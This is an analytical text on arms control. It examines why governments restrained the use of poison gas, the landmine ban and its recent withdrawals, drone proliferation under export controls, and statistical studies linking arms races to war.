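Rivals who cannot agree on which weapons to own may still agree not to use some of them. An army knows immediately when it is attacked with gas, so in the repeated game described earlier, cheating would stay hidden for one round at most. With the same payoffs as before, restraint holds if each government values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat of a painful reply can be enough, even if it would not destroy the country that attacked first. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of military deaths, yet the main European powers did not use it on the battlefield in the Second.

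### From Ypres to the Geneva Protocol

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. In January 1915, Germany fired 18,000 shells of tear gas at Russian lines, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). That April, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to enemy trenches. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this was technically legal because the canisters were not projectiles.

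Lamberth and Scharre suggest that French experiments with tear gas may have encouraged Germany to use gas. This is doubtful, since the Foreign Policy Research Institute says the French used so little that the Germans never detected it. A better explanation is that Germany hoped for a breakthrough. Nobody knew how much gas could achieve, and Germany had the stronger chemical industry, so it could expect a long lead. Britain first retaliated with gas in September 1915. By the end of the war, all the main armies on the Western Front had gas and masks that reduced its effect.

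The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of poison gas in war, however an army delivered it, but did not ban making or storing it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified it on the condition that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. They had therefore promised only not to use gas first, and they needed stocks to make their threat to retaliate believable.

### Why the gas stayed in storage

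Before the Second World War, most governments expected an enemy to use gas, and the main powers on both sides stockpiled it. Trefz, in *Re examining the history of chemical warfare part iv*, argues that the long-range bomber changed how leaders thought about gas. It had threatened soldiers at the front in the First World War, but bombers could now drop it on cities. Trefz thinks this did more than anything else to make European governments renounce first use.

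In a radio address in May 1942, Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* recounts. Germany also held back partly because its leaders overestimated what the Allies could do. Germany had nerve agents such as sarin, which were far deadlier than the Allies' mustard gas, but according to The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* it did not know that it was ahead.

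Other factors besides fear of retaliation discouraged the use of gas, especially early in the war. In 1939 Germany had few of its newest agents in a form it could deliver, and it was short of raw materials. Its army was also winning without gas. Military planners also worried that wind could blow gas back on the troops who released it, and that an advancing army would have to cross ground it had contaminated.

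These reasons are weaker for 1944, when Germany was losing and had large stocks of nerve agent. Little of its bomber fleet remained, while Allied bombers could reach almost any German city. Germany had more to fear from a gas war than its enemies did, so the threat of retaliation explains its restraint better in 1944 than in 1939.

Moral aversion cannot explain why Hitler did not use gas in battle, since his government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. Churchill told his chief military assistant, General Hastings Ismay, that it was absurd to bring morality into the question, and compared attitudes to gas with changing fashions in skirts. In 1944 he wanted his military chiefs to consider using gas, but they advised against it on practical grounds.

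Moral or political reluctance may have mattered more in the United States, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first. American forces kept that promise in 1945, when Japan could do little to American cities but could still have gassed Chinese troops in reply. A college teacher wrote for HistoryNet that after 25 years of student questions he had no fully satisfactory answer to why Hitler did not use gas in battle. Fear of retaliation is the only one of these explanations that applies to both sides in Europe throughout the war, but in the first years several others would probably have been enough without it.

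Both sides kept their stocks. The worst gas incident of the war in Europe happened when a German air raid on an Italian port hit an American ship carrying chemical weapons that the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate.

### Opponents who could not reply

Italy signed the Geneva Protocol but used gas against resistance fighters in Libya in the 1920s and against Ethiopia from 1935, according to *War and social upheaval*, a page on an amateur history site. Japan used both gas and biological weapons in China. A companion page, *World War II air campaign*, notes that the victims in such cases had neither gas nor protective equipment.

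Both countries later fought enemies who could have retaliated with gas, and neither used it against them on the battlefield. Because the governments and the weapon were the same as before, this is better evidence that fear of reprisal restrains use than German or British leaders' statements about their motives. It also fits the repeated game, in which restraint fails if the victim cannot retaliate. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iran, which at first could not retaliate in kind.

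James Morrow found a similar pattern in violations of the laws of war in general. Lamberth and Scharre summarise his study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side committed violations, the other almost always did too. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had stopped, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Treaties still helped by making clear to each side what the other would count as a violation.

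### City bombing in 1940

The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907. A rule against bombarding "undefended" cities remained, but it was of little use once bombers could get past a city's defences. Between the wars, governments failed to agree on caps for their air forces.

Britain and Germany nevertheless began the war hoping to spare each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre write that Hitler held back because he feared retaliation, not because of the law. He showed no such caution towards countries that could not hit back, and German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. In August 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz, the months-long bombing of London and other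 British cities.

The stray raid was the kind of false alarm that can wreck a strategy of retaliation, and each reply was bigger than the attack before it. But restraint was already weakening. Britain had been bombing industrial targets in German towns since May, mostly at night, and its crews could rarely hit what they aimed at, so people on the ground could not tell these raids from deliberate attacks on their homes. A British study in 1941 found that, of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

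For the rest of the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not put gas in the bombs, although both could have. The same leaders, with the same hatreds, abandoned restraint in bombing cities but kept it in using gas, so the difference must lie mainly in the weapons and the rules. A country could tell whether its enemy had used gas without having to judge what the enemy had aimed at. Air commanders also expected much more from bombing than from gas, and many believed bombing could win the war.

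A rule can fail because following it is dangerous, as happened with submarine warfare. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

### The landmine ban

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, does not depend on reprisal. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, even if an enemy does. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. Talks at the United Nations had stalled because every state had to agree, so in 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a treaty without the others. According to Global Rift's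 *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, reports that by 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. There were no formal inspections, though members must report on their progress. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by more than a decade.

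The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on use is harder to judge, because the governments that expected to need mines were the least likely to sign. There is some evidence that the stigma influenced countries that stayed out. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. But the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, so the treaty does not fully explain this restraint. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used more of them in recent years.

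Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That total is a poor test of the mine ban treaty because Myanmar, which never joined, had the most casualties, and in 2024 improvised mines, often the work of armed groups that sign no treaties, caused more casualties than factory-made ones.

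### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice to leave the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each exit took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia. Lebanon joined in the meantime, which leaves 162 states in the treaty.

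A country cannot complete its withdrawal from the mine ban treaty while it is at war. This rule should stop members from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not leave in peacetime, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members said the treaty does not allow. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine was using mines too.

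Fear of reprisal explains only part of this. A Finnish minefield harms only soldiers who enter it, so it would not punish Russia for laying mines elsewhere. Finland's main reason was that mines had come to look useful. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), lists political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic situation among the causes. It gives most weight to what the war in Ukraine taught Finns about Russian tactics.

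Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) argues that the exits signal resolve more than they add a means of defence, and that mines may harm a country's own citizens more than its enemies. The warning about civilians is well founded, but Finland plainly intends to acquire mines. In October 2026 its army said it wanted to buy a million of them from Finnish companies for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The United States also loosened its policy in December 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

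### When restraint on use held

| Case | Was the line clear? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Expected gain from going first | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | No | Not for months | Large | No |
| Gas between the main powers in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | Yes | No | Useful, at little risk | No |
| City bombing, Britain and Germany, 1940 | No | Yes | Large | No |
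| Landmines, treaty members | Yes | Not after destroying stocks | Small, until the war in Ukraine | Mostly, but not near Russia |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The ability to retaliate is not enough by itself to ensure restraint, because Britain and Germany could both bomb cities and both did. The case of landmines suggests that restraint can last without any threat of reprisal while governments think they can do without a weapon, and that it weakens when they change their minds. Horror at a weapon does little by itself, since governments have kept nuclear weapons, which are far worse than gas.

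Fear of reprisal restrained the use of gas but gave every government a reason to keep making it, because having none would have invited attack. Governments did not agree to a general ban on owning chemical weapons until 1993. The landmine treaty banned both use and stocks, so a member that leaves has very few mines and must rebuild its supply. Finland gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025 and hopes to begin producing mines in 2028.

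## Drones and the limits of export controls

Drones are as cheap as many mines, but far more governments want them, and no treaty limits how many a country may own. Vaynman and Volpe class them among the weapons whose limits are hardest to verify. Governments have relied mainly on export controls, under which countries that make a weapon refuse to sell it or sell it only to buyers they trust.

### From three owners to more than fifty

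The United States first attacked with an armed drone in November 2001, in Afghanistan. Israel and Britain followed within a few years, and the Australian Army Research Centre counts only three countries with armed drones in 2010.

Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, tracks medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which a crew flies by remote control and brings home after a strike. The best known are the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The group's *Armed drone proliferation update* (Cole, 2023) listed 34 owners in March 2023. Its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) listed 48, and its November 2026 update, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54 entries. The Australian centre now counts 118, presumably because it includes smaller weapons.

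Some of these owners have little usable force. Turkmenistan has shown its drones in parades and may have bought them for prestige, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale. Not every purchase was part of an arms race. The Maldives, for example, uses its three drones to patrol the sea. Rivalry is easier to see in the Balkans, where Serbia angrily dropped its plan to buy Turkish drones after Turkey supplied Kosovo.

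Armed groups have acquired drones even faster than states. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 groups that used them in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. These groups do not need an arms dealer, because they can convert commercial models that cost less than $1,000 (BISI, *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*). In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, so the true number is uncertain, but both counts have risen steeply.

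### A missile agreement applied to drones

The main agreement on drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), began in April 1987 as an agreement on missiles. Its 35 members aim to limit the spread of missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that the regime is voluntary. Each government decides on its own sales, and no inspector or court can overrule it.

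The members sort exports by range and payload. A missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km belongs to Category I, and members are supposed to refuse almost every request to buy one. A system that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg belongs to Category II, and members judge sales case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The regime does not control missiles and drones with a shorter range.

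The Reaper is well over the Category I line, so for years the United States sold it to very few countries. The TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so Turkey, which belongs to the regime, could sell it without breaking the strictest rule. Despite that rule, Turkey has also exported the Akinci, which can carry more than a tonne, to countries including Mali, Morocco and Azerbaijan. China and Iran are not members of the regime.

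### American restraint and its competitors

Several countries that bought other American weapons turned to China for armed drones. Saudi Arabia ordered them in 2014, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates received theirs in 2015, and Egypt and Jordan had them by 2016. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) shows that Chinese sales peaked in 2014 and that Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. From 2018 to September 2023, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 nations. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

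CNAS blames American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime for giving Chinese and Turkish sellers their opening. The case of the United Arab Emirates supports this view, since it bought Chinese and Turkish drones while pressing Washington for Reapers. But the United States would probably have lost many sales anyway. Crisis Group estimates that a Turkish TB2 costs about $5 million and a Reaper about $20 million, so buyers can better afford to risk a TB2 where an enemy might shoot it down. Turkey also delivered quickly, and its drones had already succeeded in Libya and the Caucasus. Chinese drones were cheaper still, but a US military report suggested that by 2019 only one of Iraq's was in working order.

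Iran sent drones to Russia, the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, none of which the United States would supply. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that Iran's exports of all major arms in 2021–25 were almost five times those of the previous five years, and that 73 percent went to Russia. Russia now assembles Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones in its own factory in Tatarstan, so a refusal to export finished drones cannot stop production there.

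In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with top speeds under 800 km/h, including the Reaper, as Category II under the Missile Technology Control Regime. Ford (2020), the State Department official in charge, made the government's case in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. The United States adopted its own interpretation of the regime's controls on these drones after first trying to reform them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists growing demand, Chinese sales and the needs of allies such as South Korea among the reasons. Critics answered that the decision could weaken the regime by offering others a way around it.

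Sales hardly changed at first. The State Department approved Reapers for the United Arab Emirates that same month, but President Biden's administration paused the deal. In January 2025, Biden directed agencies to be more flexible towards certain partners with strong export controls, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The larger change came in September 2025, when the State Department said it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. An official said the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The decision cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 Reapers. The United States was still refusing to give large drones to Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture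 the technology.

Exporters face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. A seller can take the whole market if the others refuse to sell, while one that refuses when others sell loses money and influence without keeping the weapon from the buyer. Washington loosened its export rules in 2020 and 2025 largely to avoid the second outcome.

### The competition in Ukraine

Ukraine used its TB2 drones heavily against Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion. It lost at least eight, and observers have rarely seen the others since that August. When American senators urged their government to send Reaper drones, Ukrainian pilots and US officials argued that Russian air defences would shoot them down. Later losses suggest they were right. According to the Small Wars Journal, the United States has lost more than 70 Reapers and older Predators to the Houthis and Iran, at a cost of over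 $1 billion.

Both sides turned to small drones cheap enough to lose. At the prices above, one Reaper costs the same as 20,000 commercial drones. Many of the small drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones (FPVs), which a pilot steers into the target using a live video feed.

Ukraine made a few hundred drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024, and it expects to make about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) ("Ukraine made 8–9 million FPV drones this year") gives a larger figure for FPVs alone. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that output had reached 10 million a year and that the target was 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Some of the difference between these estimates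 may come from counting capacity as output. Even the lowest estimate for 2026 is more than three times the 2024 output.

Drones were causing about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties by April 2026, according to Goxho's (2026) policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels. Russia had stopped moving troops in large formations. Ukrinform's *Наступного року РФ може використати проти України близько 20 мільйонів дронів* ("Next year Russia may use about 20 million drones against Ukraine") (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the European Union's defence commissioner, warned in November that Russia could use some 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027. He was arguing for European help with defences, so the figure is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

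Each successful defence has prompted a change in the attacker's drones. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. Software that lets a drone complete its attack after losing contact solves the same problem. Ukrainian companies try new designs at the front and revise them quickly, since a failed design costs little.

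The same thing is happening with long-range drones. Ukraine learned to shoot down propeller-driven Shaheds, and Russia has been replacing them with faster jet-powered ones. Russia launched about 530 of these in August 2026 and more than 2,730 in September, when Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia might launch up to 6,500 in November (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

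About 1,230 of the September drones got through. If Russia launched 6,500 in a month, as Koretskyi's figure has it, Ukraine would have to intercept 81 percent of them to keep the number getting through the same. His figure may be too high, since it would mean about 217 launches a day and Russia launched 77 on 16 November. Ukraine is escalating too. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night that month.

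### What has slowed the drone race

Fear of reprisal has not restrained drone attacks between Russia and Ukraine. Both countries can retaliate in kind and do so almost every night, whereas the same ability helped deter gas attacks in Europe during the Second World War. One difference is that drones have been useful from the start, and neither side thinks giving them up would help it win.

Ukraine's manufacturers are limited mainly by shortages of money and skilled workers, and by Russian strikes. Many workers have gone abroad or are fighting. Landlords do not want to let buildings that could become targets, and Meduza reports that many start-ups compete for the same funds. Some companies are therefore expanding abroad. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened a factory in Estonia, and others are setting up drone production in Britain and Germany. This eases the shortage of space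 and capital, and spreads the ability to make drones to more countries.

State purchasing has nonetheless continued to grow. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the defense ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline, and it covers only deliveries under state contracts, not all Ukrainian production.

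A shortage of trained crews can delay the use of larger drones. Niger received six TB2s in May 2022, but its base was unfinished and its crews were still in training. Sellers can supply crews. Turkish contractors may have flown Azerbaijan's TB2s in the 2020 war with Armenia, and contractors probably operate the drones of one of the armies in Libya. Among criminal groups, experience seems to spread as people move between groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. It also cites reports that cartel members later joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones.

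Parts are a more promising target for controls because drone makers depend heavily on China for them. Bloomberg's sources estimated that Russia got nearly 90 percent of its sanctioned critical components and technology from China, up from 80 percent a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The estimate covers more than drones, but it suggests that Western sanctions moved much of the trade to China without ending it.

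On 18 November 2026 China began to require export licences for certain drone engines, electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules. Some of the engines power the Shahed drones that Russia assembles. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the rules but said that they did not cover some critical parts. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that the same package eased exports of some drone products that civilians now use widely. The rules are less than three weeks old, and their effect will depend on how strictly Chinese officials enforce them.

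### The talks on autonomous weapons

No binding agreement specifically covers armed drones, and existing export arrangements address only part of the problem, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in its 2026 yearbook. The closest subject under negotiation is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new treaty.

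In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine were among the abstainers. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, and India has called a new treaty premature. The United States voted for the resolution but has preferred non-binding principles. Several of the most important makers and users of drones are therefore unwilling to commit to a treaty. SIPRI says the war in Ukraine has also made consensus harder in multilateral forums generally.

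Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks without the reluctant states, as Canada did with landmines. But a ban on autonomous attacks would lack the clear line that helped the rule against gas, because an army usually cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Jamming also makes autonomy more valuable, so armies would be most tempted to break the ban in a war like the one in Ukraine.

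### Whether export controls bought time

India offers the best evidence that export controls slowed the spread of armed drones. It sought armed American drones for many years and spent more than a decade trying to develop its own, an effort it abandoned in January 2024. It ordered 31 American drones that October and does not expect them until 2029. India was unlikely to buy from China, its rival, or from Turkey, which had armed Pakistan, so the American refusal to sell delayed it by years.

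Most buyers had more than one possible supplier. Azerbaijan ordered Turkish TB2s in June 2020 and used them in a war that autumn. Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before cancelling it in 2022, but by then it had Chinese drones, and it has since bought Turkish ones. Large drones are difficult to design, so refusing to sell can delay a country that has only one possible supplier. Once China and Turkey were selling too, most buyers had to wait only as long as it took to place an order and train a crew.

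The MTCR may have helped limit armed drones to a few countries for some years, although those countries were also almost the only ones able to make them. Governments did not use that time to agree on rules about who could own drones or how they could use them. They had no such period with small drones, because hobbyists and businesses could already buy the parts and the finished aircraft.

Controls on a cheap, dual-use weapon are therefore most likely to work on whichever component has the fewest makers, and China makes many of the components for drones. This gives China a means of restraint that the 35 members of the MTCR never had, and it can use it for its own purposes. In August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026), China tightened its review of drone and parts exports to the United States. That was more than three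 months before it restricted the engines that Russia was using.

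## How well the models fit the historical record

Battleships, gas, mines and drones are a small set of cases, and historians know them well partly because they were dramatic. Political scientists have also counted large numbers of arms races, mainly to find out whether they lead to war. That question is narrower than what restrains a race, but the counts give some idea of how often races end in war, the worst outcome.

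### Three counts

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' growth rates. He treated a high product as an arms race. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the analysis for 1816 to 1970 with a different index and found almost no link between arms races and war. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by applying several measures to several lists of disputes. The last row below shows her count using Diehl's index.

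| Year of study | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The 1997 result is hard to attribute to chance. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars, but 14 did. If the disputes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000. Diehl's data show a difference in the same direction, with disputes becoming wars almost twice as often after a race, but they include only 13 such disputes. Three of those became wars, when about two would be expected if races made no difference. Chance would produce a gap like that about 30 percent of the time, so his sample is too small to show that races are harmless.

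### Why the counts differ

Wallace's index multiplied the growth rates of two rivals' budgets, so it could count one country's buildup as a race. If one budget grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the product is 90, the same as for budgets growing at 9 and 10 percent. Critics also could not reproduce the index, because Wallace never published the scores.

The world wars were a bigger problem. If Britain, France and Russia fight Germany and Austria-Hungary, a list of country pairs counts this as six wars, and budgets had risen in all six pairs because most of Europe was arming. Wallace split both world wars into pairs like this, and they supplied most of his evidence. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war had been going on for years.

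Diehl's changes cut the number of wars that followed an arms race from 23 to 3 but raised the number of wars without a prior race from 3 to 9. Merging pairs can only lower a count, so the increase must come from his different measure of a race or his different list of disputes.

Sample found that removing the contested pairs from the world wars hardly affected her result. She also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years of the dispute. By her figures, a race roughly triples the chance that a dispute becomes a war, although about three-quarters of the disputes that follow a race do not escalate to war.

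### Rivals with and without disputes

All three counts start from a dispute, so they leave out any race that deterred both sides from entering a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by starting from pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993 and identifying races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that races deterred either.

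Hostility could still explain the whole link between arms races and war, since governments that expect a war will arm for it. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked for tests that could show whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Rider, Findley and Diehl concluded in 2011 that the link depends on long rivalry. But later work by Sample suggests that buildups had an effect of their own before 1946, according to a review by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou. The research has not settled which view is right, partly because long rivals are also the states most likely to arm against each other.

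*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the count to smaller states. Mutual buildups made escalation more likely between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Disputes over territory were much more dangerous than others under almost all conditions. Sample found no pattern of escalation among major powers after the Second World War. Nuclear deterrence could explain that, but the alliances and the list of major powers changed at the same time.

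The results of these studies depend on how they define a buildup, as the case of Greece and Turkey shows. Nioutsikos and colleagues divided the two countries' history into periods of greater and lesser rivalry. They counted a mutual buildup only when both countries' military spending grew faster than normal for the period. On that measure, Greece and the Ottoman Empire had one mutual buildup between 1866 and 1924, in 1910–13, and it can be linked to only 2 of their 14 disputes. When they counted any sustained growth on both sides, 40 to 57 percent of the disputes fell within a buildup. Between 1930 and 1956, when Greece and Turkey were not rivals, both built up their forces in response to other threats and had no disputes with each other.

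### Races in numbers and races in quality

Another possibility is that some kinds of race are more dangerous than others. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, compared 13 races since 1840. He distinguished races in numbers, in which rivals add more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace their weapons with better types.

He thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war than races in quality, for two reasons. The side with more money and determination eventually gains a lead that the other cannot close, and the side falling behind may prefer to fight before that happens. A race in numbers also takes ever more money and men from civilian life, so governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. In a race in quality, each new weapon gives the side that is behind a fresh start, and spending moves from old weapons to new ones.

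The Anglo-French naval race is his main example of a race in quality. France began far behind but moved quickly to steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. France then turned to ironclads, wooden ships with iron armour. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, against 7 in Britain. By 1866 Britain led 19 to 13, and the navies had returned to their pre-1841 ratio of three to two without a war.

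The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 labelled each race, drawing on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. In their table, four of the six finished races purely in numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six in which quality played some part. All five wars were part of the two world wars, so the table has the same weakness as Wallace's count and gives less support than it first appears to.

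Huntington also argued that war is most likely early in a race. In the editors' table, the races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, and those that faded lasted twenty. Part of this gap arises because war ends races that might otherwise have lasted longer.

His claim that new weapons need not raise budgets has weaker support. He pointed out that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain had introduced the dreadnought. But Britain had other reasons to economise in those years, and its spending soon rose well past the earlier level. By then Britain and Germany were competing in both numbers and quality, as Russia and Ukraine now do with drones.

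### The four predictions against the cases

None of these counts tests the game-theory models directly, because they record whether a race led to war and contain little information on cost, visibility or building time. The individual cases are better evidence on those factors.

| Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Races slow when arming is costly | Argentina and Chile, 1902; Germany after 1912; Brazil, 1913 | Britain and Germany, 1906–12, while battleships rose in price |
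| Races slow when arming is visible | The 1922 limits on battleships, with none on aircraft or armies | Battleships before 1914; Japan's exit from the naval treaties |
| Races slow when weapons are slow to pay off | Argentina and Chile, 1902; drones in Ukraine, which are quick to pay off and quick to multiply | Britain, 1909; Japan, 1941 |
| Races slow when winning is not decisive | French and British ironclads, 1858–66 | Drones in Ukraine |

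Cost was a better predictor of which side would give up than of when it would do so. Germany gave up before Britain, but only after six years of rising prices. Huntington adds that expense leads to an agreement only when it burdens both sides about equally. In 1899 Russia, short of money, proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets, and a German delegate replied that his country was growing richer every year.

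Argentina and Chile were under similar financial strain, but it was not enough to restrain them either. Huntington describes an 1899 agreement to restrict their spending, which failed within two years when their border dispute flared up again. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that Chile must "either make use of her armaments or reduce them", a choice that also appears in Fearon's model. Chile signed a treaty, and no government in any of these races clearly went to war to escape the expense.

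The visibility of weapons explains well which ones governments limited, but poorly when they did so. Battleships were easy to count in 1912, 1922 and 1936, but governments reached a durable agreement only in 1922. Nothing in the record supports the prediction that limits would fail once hidden building became easier. Japan left the naval treaties, Russia the CFE treaty and Finland the mine ban because their governments came to value the limits less, while the ability to detect cheating had not changed. The repeated game holds the payoffs fixed, so it cannot represent this change in how governments valued the limits.

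The models were wrong about building time. In them, a long delay is reassuring because the other side has time to reply. But in the games each side's weapons arrive as soon as it builds them, whereas a real navy can know about a rival's ship two or three years before it arrives. A government that knows it is about to fall behind has a reason to fight while it can still win, which is partly why Japan attacked in 1941.

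In 1914 Greece came close to doing the same. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire arranged to acquire two dreadnoughts, including the one Brazil could no longer afford. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. Nioutsikos and colleagues describe how the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and his chief military planner, Ioannis Metaxas, began to seriously consider attacking first. Then the First World War broke out, Britain seized the Ottoman ships, and Greece no longer had a reason to hurry. Huntington had observed that war becomes more likely just before military superiority changes hands. A long building time makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives rivals without an agreement a deadline for attacking.

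The fourth prediction is the hardest to score, because nobody knows in advance whether a lead will be decisive. The ironclads fit well. France led for several years but gained no lasting advantage before Britain caught up, and it stopped trying. Huntington suggests that the 1922 treaty succeeded partly because many people, especially in the United States, already thought the battleship was past its peak. Drones do not fit, since no drone has decided the war in Ukraine, yet production there has more than tripled in two years. But the prediction was about rivals at peace, who can both gain by holding back, and Russia and Ukraine are at war.

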